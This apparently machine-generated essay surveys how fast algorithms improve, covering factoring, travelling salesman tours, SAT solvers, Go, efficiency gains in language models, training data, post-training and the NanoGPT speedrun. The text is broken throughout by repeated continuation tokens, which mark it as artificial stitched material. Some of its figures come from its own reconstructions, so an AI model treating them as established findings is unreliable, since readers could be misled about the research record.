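The number field sieve is still far from being able to factor the 2048-bit numbers that most websites use. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, estimates that factoring one would take 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, while an older 1024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind found a way in November to reduce the cost of factoring 1024-bit keys.

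These estimates could soon be out of date. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the systems affected, so it isn't clear whether there is a faster way to factor. If so, factoring would be much easier than the public records suggest.

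### Travelling salesman tours

For most of these problems, nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. The travelling salesman problem is an exception, because one can bound the possible improvement for a particular set of cities without knowing the shortest route. The length of any valid tour is an upper bound on the shortest length, and a relaxed version of the problem, of the kind that mixed integer solvers use, gives a lower bound.

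In the travelling salesman problem with randomly scattered cities, always going to the nearest unvisited city produces tours about 25 per cent longer than the standard lower bound. Repeatedly replacing two links whenever this shortens the tour reduces the excess to about 5 per cent. In 1973 Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan reduced it to about 2 per cent with a method that changes a variable number of links at once. Keld Helsgaun's version from around 2000 gets below 1 per cent. The shortest possible tours are themselves about 0.7 per cent above the bound, so little further improvement is possible.

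The best known tours for some very large travelling salesman problems are also close to optimal. Helsgaun's best tour through 1.9 million towns and other places around the world is less than 0.05 per cent longer than a proven lower bound. For a set of 100,000 points that forms a picture of the Mona Lisa, the best known tour, from 2009, is within 0.002 per cent of the lower bound. Future researchers can't shorten these tours by more than those margins. They can still find equally good tours faster, which would help a company that has to plan new routes every few minutes.

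A chart of tour length would show a plateau, while a chart of the time needed to get within 1 per cent of the optimum might still show rapid progress. The worst-case guarantee tracks neither measure, since researchers have barely improved on the factor of 1.5 in decades.

### Why practice improves smoothly and theory jumps

SAT solvers improved for thirty years, while the best worst-case bound on running time for formulas with long clauses hardly changed. The algorithm that refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) then lowered that bound enormously, but no practical solver got faster.

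The simplex method for linear programming, from 1947, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed inputs. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made the ellipsoid method work well in practice, whereas versions of the simplex method have worked extremely well despite having no such guarantee.

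Theoretical advances sometimes only catch up with practice. Since 1992, the best proven running time for factoring had grown with the size of the number about as fast as the quadratic sieve's does. On 25 November 2026, Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic that lowers this growth rate to the number field sieve's. Programmers had already been using the number field sieve for thirty years, relying on a plausible but unproved estimate of its speed. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, calls the proof a theoretical milestone and not a threat to encryption.

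Worst-case bounds improve in jumps because, as in Sherry and Thompson's survey, gradual tuning doesn't change the formula for running time. Changing it takes an idea that works on every possible input, and such ideas are rare.

Practical measures average over many inputs, so they can hide large differences between individual problems. In Grace's SAT data, some problems became many times faster to solve in two years, while a few became several times slower. In Marques-Silva's collection, solvers often went straight from running out of time on a problem to solving it in a few seconds. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the smoothness of progress in linear programming to averaging over problems of varying difficulty. A company that cares about one particular schedule may see no progress for years and then a sudden improvement.

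Solvers also have many parts, most of which developers can improve separately. In McNerney and colleagues' model, that is the condition for fast and fairly steady progress. Developers can also test a change overnight on a few hundred stored problems.

Even a method with a better growth rate may not cause a visible jump, because it usually overtakes the old method at the problem size where both take about the same time. When the number field sieve took the factoring record from the quadratic sieve in 1996, it needed only a fraction of the computing time, but the record rose by just one digit. The new method's benefit came over the next 24 years, as the numbers got longer and its advantage grew.

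### How much these fields resemble AI research

One objection to using these records to forecast AI is that the fields are too different. Specialists have spent decades refining solvers for a few precisely defined problems, whereas progress in AI has depended more on fairly simple new designs, such as the Transformer, that changed how researchers approached a problem. Testing a new design for a large language model also costs far more than testing a change to a SAT solver, so the steady incremental work that produced the smooth curves may be harder to repeat in AI. On this view, younger fields would be a better guide.

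These fields had new designs too, so we can check how such designs affected the rate of progress. Clause learning changed SAT solving, and neural networks changed chess programs. Go is the closest case to modern AI research. In March 2013 a leading program, Crazy Stone, beat a professional player with a head start of four stones. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, programs should have drawn level with such professionals in about 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which relied on deep neural networks, beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, somewhat ahead of the trend and with much more hardware than earlier programs had used. Ten months later, DeepMind had a version it estimated to be three stones stronger, a gain that would have taken three years at the old rate.

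The old trend in Go predicted reasonably well when programs would reach professional level, even though they got there by a new method, but it was a poor guide to how fast they would improve once that method worked. Grace suggests treating the fast-improving domains as an indication of the high end of progress, but Go programs soon improved faster than their own historical rate.

Grace's data are also limited as a guide to AI because they mostly track how much performance improved, with little information about how many people worked on each problem or for how long. We therefore can't tell from them whether progress continued only because research teams grew while the returns to each researcher's work fell. This matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if AI systems multiplied the amount of research.

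## Experiments on where efficiency gains in language models came from

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. Its loss measures the size of its prediction errors. Losses have fallen steeply since 2012, but developers have also trained models with vastly more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

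### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used a formula that relates a model's loss, L, to its size:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues represented better algorithms as a yearly percentage increase in N and D, as if each newer model were larger and trained on more text than it really was. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two increases combine into a yearly gain in compute.

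By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though later papers often date that gain from 2012. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same nine years.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the total. No comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. They assumed that better algorithms help by the same factor at every scale, and their method can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Newer models also tended to be bigger, so the effects of time and scale are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for this kind of bias could shrink the estimate about tenfold.

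### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation. They compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Component | What it does | Newer version | Gain |
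|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, position | Keeps numbers in the network in a steady range | Before each block instead of after | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Adjusts parameters after each error | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Lets the network learn curved relationships | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
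| Normalisation, formula | As above | RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of each training step | Cosine decay instead of older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Next they built a "Retro" Transformer with old versions of everything in the table except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

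They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car is designed for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since single training runs give combined gains of 2.7 and 5.9 instead of 1.33 and 7.9. Either way, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total.

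The total at this scale is about 76-fold, even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token). That leaves a gap of roughly 290-fold.

### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones in a passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best remaining loss at each amount of compute, C:

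- Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

With ten times as much compute, the Transformer's remaining loss falls by 19 per cent and the LSTM's by 14 per cent, so the LSTM falls further behind. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, the LSTM needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The compute-equivalent gain is this number divided by C, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

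The switch to Transformers was thus a scale-dependent improvement, like the newer SAT solvers that gained most from modern computers. The gain from changes made to Transformers since 2017 hardly varies with scale, because the Retro Transformer's exponent of 0.089 was close to the modern one's 0.093.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching to transformers gave about a 77-fold efficiency gain at 2017 levels of compute. Hernandez and Brown had found a similar gain, 61-fold, for English-to-French translation. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate was lower, at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46.

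### The Chinchilla correction

The second large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to use compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into bigger models. By their formula, 100 times as much compute called for about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it was better to increase both about equally, which in this example means about tenfold each. They trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

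Kaplan's team tested fairly small models, for which the two recipes work about equally well. Under Gundlach and colleagues' equation, switching to the Chinchilla recipe improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The error therefore wasted little compute and was hard to notice until training runs became very large.

They then combined all the gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the amount of computation they use for a notable model of 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

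| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, but that gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations that the study didn't test, or errors in the exponents could explain the difference.

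### How one change can look like years of progress

Suppose a laboratory switches from LSTMs to Transformers and trains its first one with 10¹⁸ operations. Every two years it trains another with ten times as much compute, but it never changes the algorithm again. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves give these results:

| Year | Operations | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the first Transformer design |
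|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 220 | 1 |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 540 | 1 |
| 6 | 10²¹ | 1,300 | 1 |
| 8 | 10²² | 3,200 | 1 |

Although nobody at the laboratory has had a new idea for eight years, efficiency grows by 56 per cent a year compared with LSTMs, forming a straight line on a logarithmic chart. It doesn't grow at all compared with the laboratory's first Transformer.

The same thing happens with the real growth in compute, about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without knowing which algorithm is the baseline.

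### Flat at small scale, fast at large scale

Progress in a field can also seem to level off for someone with a small computer while it continues quickly for someone with a large one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain over ten years. Chips that double in speed every two years gain 32-fold in that time. At the largest scales, the gain from algorithms was in the thousands.

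Small tests can also miss useful ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on models too small for memory to be a serious problem. It became important when models grew. In the paper's tests on a 165-million-parameter model, three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer itself at large scale.

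Small tests sometimes aren't sensitive enough to detect an improvement. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier comparisons of architectures with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, in which most of the differences disappeared after careful tuning. The benefit of Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on its neighbours, was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the same layers gave a clear benefit. A researcher who had seen only the smaller comparisons could easily have dropped the idea, though these results don't prove that the benefit itself grows with scale.

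Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) suggests that each new level of compute opens a new pool of possible improvements. In Evenson and Kislev's terms, more compute would then provide new distributions to draw from as well as more draws. It would also make the best ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers would need little judgement to notice it.

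Efficiency gains could slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold with the historical growth in compute, but 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer itself, so later changes would have added little at that scale.

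Some gains shrink with scale. Filtering out poor training text helps small models, but one study that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If many techniques behave like this, rapid progress on small models could lead people to overestimate progress at the frontier.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. They had to extrapolate the LSTM curve over about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 levels of compute, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total efficiency gain.

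They tested this by making the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller. Even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The central estimate has also changed, from 6,930 in the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 to 3,360 in the latest version. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all of these tests, so their share is more reliable than the total.

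A fairer comparison might also change the exponents. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but hardly studied LSTMs at large scale, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers probably have a bigger advantage on longer texts.

The study may also have missed some useful changes. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach's follow-up from March 2026, reports that the experiments imply a 2.85-fold efficiency gain for small models between 2019 and 2023, while records from a contest to train such models quickly imply a 6.8-fold gain. Some of the contest's tricks may work only on its particular task, but Gundlach thinks the original study likely overlooked some innovations.

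Anson Ho, whose estimate the study set out to explain, largely accepted its main point. Ho wrote in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that nearly all existing estimates had been misleading because they ignored scale-dependence and better data. But Ho objected to relying on one small study, and noted that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that come only from scaling up an old innovation can't explain this progress, but better data might.

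### Byrnes's tenfold estimate

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and argues that the core learning algorithm has improved by perhaps a factor of ten since the Transformer. Byrnes allows a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered, and 2 for changes they left out. A tenfold gain over about eight years is roughly 30 per cent a year. The estimate excludes the Chinchilla correction, which Byrnes treats as fixing a mistake.

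Byrnes accepts that other advances mattered too. They let models handle much longer texts, run more efficiently on their hardware, learn from better data, or acquire skills that a measure of training efficiency doesn't capture. But gains from better hardware use are limited, because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip. On this view, the core algorithm got close to its limit fairly soon after the Transformer appeared, at least among designs of that type.

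The estimate conflicts with what some insiders have said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. At that rate, seven years would give a gain of about 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice, once as better algorithms and once as better hardware. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and that progress may have been slower in earlier years. Byrnes also admits to having no experience training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal.

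Another reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had left more than 40 innovations untested. The reader's examples came from recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Among these innovations were compressing the information that a Transformer stores about earlier text, better methods of sharing work among the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, and the Muon optimiser, which the reader credited with a roughly twofold gain. One of the study's researchers replied that these were important but came after mid-2023, when the study's period ends.

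That answers the criticism of the study but not the criticism of Byrnes's estimate, which covers the years up to 2026. Ten independent innovations that each gave a 1.3-fold gain would together give about a 14-fold gain, which is more than Byrnes's total. If they interfered with each other as much as the components of the Retro Transformer did, the combined gain would be far smaller. The mixture-of-experts figure may also be too low. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain was still rising with scale.

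There is also a dispute about whether scaling alone could have misled Ho and colleagues in the way Byrnes describes. Their data include models of different sizes from the same years. If algorithms had not improved, a small Transformer from 2023 would have been no better than one of the same size from 2018, and a good statistical method should have detected this. But newer models were usually bigger, so the data may not have been good enough for the method to detect it.

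### Gains from better data

Changes in training data may have mattered more than changes in algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2 with the later Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that other AI systems had written to prepare it for the usual tests. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

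Better training data may not explain much of the 22,000-fold estimate, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Byrnes points out that better data help only slightly with such predictions. Data are a much more plausible explanation for gains on mathematics or coding tests, where developers can supply the kind of examples a model needs.

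Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the two explanations. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

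When Patel and Han changed both recipe and data, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because each adds a fairly constant number of points to the test score. But the same number of points can correspond to different savings in compute.

The choice of test also affects the results. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the questions were mostly about general knowledge in plain English. Large models may also benefit less from careful selection, since they have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. And most of the datasets are selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how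 much better selection can help.

Even when an older model does better than a newer one, the cause can be unclear. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. A reader of Byrnes's essay took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much text from books.

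How developers use data can matter as much as its quality. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019 on the same test with fewer than 10 billion training tokens instead of perhaps 100 billion. A better dataset probably explains only part of this tenfold gain, because OpenAI likely trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and models learn less from repeated text than from new text. Gundlach suspects that better data quality, with the amount of text held fixed, gave a two- to fourfold gain over that period.

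Data and algorithms are hard to separate. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself, so its algorithm produced its training data. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but doesn't by itself produce a better one.

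### Reasoning models and post-training

None of these experiments covers the main source of recent progress, which is the training done after a model has learned to predict text. This later training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though they cost much more to run.

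*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, then calculated how far other models exceeded the ability this predicted for their compute. The compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 a year, with a plausible range of 1 to 50. Progress on the scale nearly doubled in speed from about April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out. But the method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated cases in which there was none.

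MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score. Such estimates depend on a few models and can be badly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. In his February essay, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

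Other evidence suggests that much of the progress came from scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) breaks down the improvement between Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a broad test of knowledge. The score, measured as the log-odds of a correct answer, rose by 2.5. Scaling contributed 2.9 and algorithmic progress shared across the industry only 0.7, while differences between developers and models offset part of these gains. Better methods mattered much more for building small models that reached a modest score.

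*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. It estimates the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of the tests, the limits estimated from older models also described newer ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising.

This fits the idea that reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answers, and it may explain part of the disagreement between the estimates. A scale that gives a lot of weight to mathematics and coding will show much faster progress than one based on general knowledge. Reinforcement learning may also help larger models more, because it needs some successes to reinforce and small models often fail every time. Forethought thinks this is likely but found no conclusive evidence. Developers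 publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to work out the trend.

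## Speedruns and hardware limits: repeated attempts at one fixed target

Estimates of progress in language models disagree partly because the models, their training text and the tests all changed at once. A contest with fixed rules holds most of these constant. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train one small language model as fast as possible on one type of machine.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

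The task, according to a copy of the rules on Ecosyste.ms, is to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using eight H100 chips. At that loss, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 performs about as well. Because the hardware is fixed, none of the progress comes from better chips.

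The NanoGPT speedrun started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records and describes the latest, a time of 6.7 seconds from October 2026, which is 400 times faster than the original program.

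The table shows how many new records each halving of the time took.

| Time | New records | Largest single cut |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 22.5 minutes | 3 | 30% |
| 22.5 to 11.3 minutes | 4 | 32% |
| 11.3 to 5.6 minutes | 4 | 30% |
| 5.6 to 2.8 minutes | 16 | 10% |
| 169 to 84 seconds | 52 | 5% |
| 84 to 42 seconds | 12 | 41% |
| 42 to 10.5 seconds (two halvings) | 1 | 83% |

Two of the best-known early gains came from new tools. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others developed for the contest, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It evens out each update to a block of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate it. FlexAttention cut the time from 7.2 to 5 minutes. It lets programmers specify which earlier tokens each token can attend to, and generates fast code that skips the rest. The largest cut of 2024, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, came from a bundle of small changes to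 the network.

After that, most of the 52 records between 169 and 84 seconds cut the time by about 1 per cent or less, through changes such as faster communication between chips or a better schedule for the learning rate. Updating PyTorch, the software library the contest uses, had made training 9 per cent faster in 2024, but later updates cut the time by only 2.4 and then 1.1 per cent. Anyone looking at the chart in early 2026 could reasonably have concluded that the record was close to the fastest possible time.

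Then one submission cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds by combining half a dozen changes, and Brunborg cut it to 6.7. The machine's CPUs had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the benefit comes from stock phrases, but the effect is most striking on quotations. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and similar texts, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record model's loss is below 0.2.

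This is a real gain under the rules, but the target is an average loss, so near-perfect predictions on repeated text can offset mediocre ones elsewhere. A network that needs the table to reach 3.28 has probably learned less than one that reaches it without the table. The small improvements may well have meant that the older approach was near its limit, while the problem as stated still allowed at least another tenfold gain.

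### Can a fitted curve reveal the floor?

Video-game players have run contests of this kind for much longer. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, analysed 1,731 world records for finishing games as fast as possible, in 25 categories. They found that the improvement from one record to the next, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two times, shrinks roughly as

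A × t^β,

where t is the number of records so far and A and β are constants. If β is −1, the typical improvement halves whenever the number of records doubles.

Whether β is below that value also determines whether the record has a floor above zero. If β is below −1, all future improvements add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, and the record approaches a floor above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the improvements add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, and the record eventually approaches zero. In principle, one could use β to detect a floor long before the record reaches it.

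The method does badly in practice. When Erdil and Sevilla used only the first 10 records in each category, the average β was −1.30, which implies a floor. With the first 50 records, it was −0.93, which implies no floor. The fit with more data gave an impossible answer, because nobody can finish a game in zero time.

Erdil and Sevilla's machine learning data, which end in November 2021, have the same problem. Across several hundred benchmarks, β was about −0.5, with no sign of a floor. They reasonably took this to mean that the benchmarks were still far from saturation. They also suspected that most benchmarks have some error that no model can remove, and expected the trend to change as models got close to it, but the curve gave no indication of when that would happen.

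For the NanoGPT records, a small change in the exponent β greatly changes the estimate of how much improvement remains. The first 79 improvements, which brought the record down to 84 seconds, fit a power law with β very close to −1. If the latest of T improvements was a fraction r, the power law implies that the remaining improvements add up to rT/(−β − 1). The table uses this formula with T = 80 and r = 1 per cent, which was about the contest's pace at the time.

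| β | Implied floor |
|---|---|
| −1 or higher | None |
| −1.1 | 0.03 seconds |
| −1.2 | 1.5 seconds |
| −1.5 | 17 seconds |
| −2 | 38 seconds |

We can't reliably distinguish −1 from −1.2 with eighty noisy records, so we can learn almost nothing from the fit about where the floor is. Contest records have already fallen below two of the floors in the table.

The model also predicted the pace poorly. With β at −1, the next halving should have taken about 130 more records, but it took 12. Erdil and Sevilla left such breaks out of their model because only a few of their 25 game categories had one and none seemed to have two. Under the model, about one improvement in fifty should be more than seven times the expected size, but the last two NanoGPT records were about 50 and 180 times the typical size.

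The fits are more useful for short-range predictions. The model's average error in predicting the next record in a video game was 0.59 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent for assuming no improvement. For machine-learning benchmarks, the errors were 10.6 and 16.9 per cent respectively.

Erdil and Sevilla also used the records to test whether progress comes from random draws at a constant rate. If it did, the wait for each new record should be about 2.7 times the previous wait. In both games and machine learning, the waits instead stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. The model can fit this pattern if the number of draws grows exponentially, as Jones assumes for recipes, but Erdil and Sevilla object that with a freely chosen rate and distribution it could fit any series of records.

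### Ten thousand attempts by AI agents

One branch of the contest fixes everything except the optimiser and a few related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect reports letting two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on this branch for two weeks. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990 at the time.

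Almost all of this came from tuning and combining methods people had already published. In one phase, the company required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude found one of its most useful components, a variant called Contra-Muon, only because a restart led it to recheck recent human submissions. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had them try this, removing harmful components saved about 20 steps, a third of the final margin over the human record.

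Newer models have done much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 of them over 153 runs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps and closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, which had by then improved to about 2,600. It made roughly half of its total gain in the first day, reaching 3,010 steps, and needed more than a week for the other half. This looks like diminishing returns within a restricted set of options, although a single run is weak evidence of a trend.

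### What a chip's peak speed rules out

Some of the contest's gains came from keeping the chips busier, and the limit on those gains is known exactly. Utilisation, the number of useful operations a program carries out per second divided by the chip's rated maximum, can't exceed 100 per cent.

Karpathy's nanochat is a later project that trains a model to the level of the largest GPT-2. Its documentation on Mintlify records a run of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds. On eight H100s, that is 494 trillion operations per second per chip. The H100's peak is 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at half their peak speed, and better programming could at most double their speed with those numbers. The documentation also recommends 8-bit numbers for part of the work, for which the peak is twice as high. The maximum possible speedup is therefore somewhere between twofold and fourfold.

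Published hardware utilization figures for large training runs have stayed in a similar range for years, which makes progress appear to have stopped. DeepMind's Gopher ran at about 32 per cent in 2021 and Google's PaLM at 46 per cent in 2022. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model, and ByteDance reached 55 per cent on a system of more than 12,000 chips.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that engineers must work constantly just to keep utilisation level, because the hardware keeps changing. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and calculation speed has been growing faster than memory speed. Nvidia's A100 can do about 153 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and its successor, the H100, can do about 295. A program that did 153 operations per byte could keep an A100 fully busy,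 but it would run an H100 at only 52 per cent of its peak until engineers rewrote it to reuse each number more often. Larger systems also make utilisation harder to maintain, because more chips have to wait for data from one another.

Byrnes suspects double counting in Amodei's estimate, which could arise as follows. In Byrnes's example, a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their rated speed, buys more chips, drops to 40 per cent because of the extra communication, and then gets back to 60. That recovery makes training 1.5 times as fast as it was at 40 per cent. If the company calls this algorithmic progress and also counts the new chips at their full rated speed, it counts the same 1.5-fold gain twice.

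This kind of tuning can yield gains only until the hardware is fully utilised. Byrnes guesses that, with the hardware and training method fixed, it might give a 20-fold gain over a careless first version and perhaps a threefold gain over one that people have already worked on for many months. FlashAttention, which rearranges part of a Transformer's calculation to reduce memory traffic, by itself made some training setups about three times as fast.

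The gains from smaller number formats are also limited. Using fewer bits per number lets a chip do more operations per second and move less data, but loses some precision. As the speedrun time fell from 169 to 67 seconds, the largest cut, 8 per cent, came from a set of changes that moved more of the arithmetic to 8 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 is only four halvings. Even if each halving doubled the speed and did no harm, which is very optimistic, the total speedup would be 16-fold.

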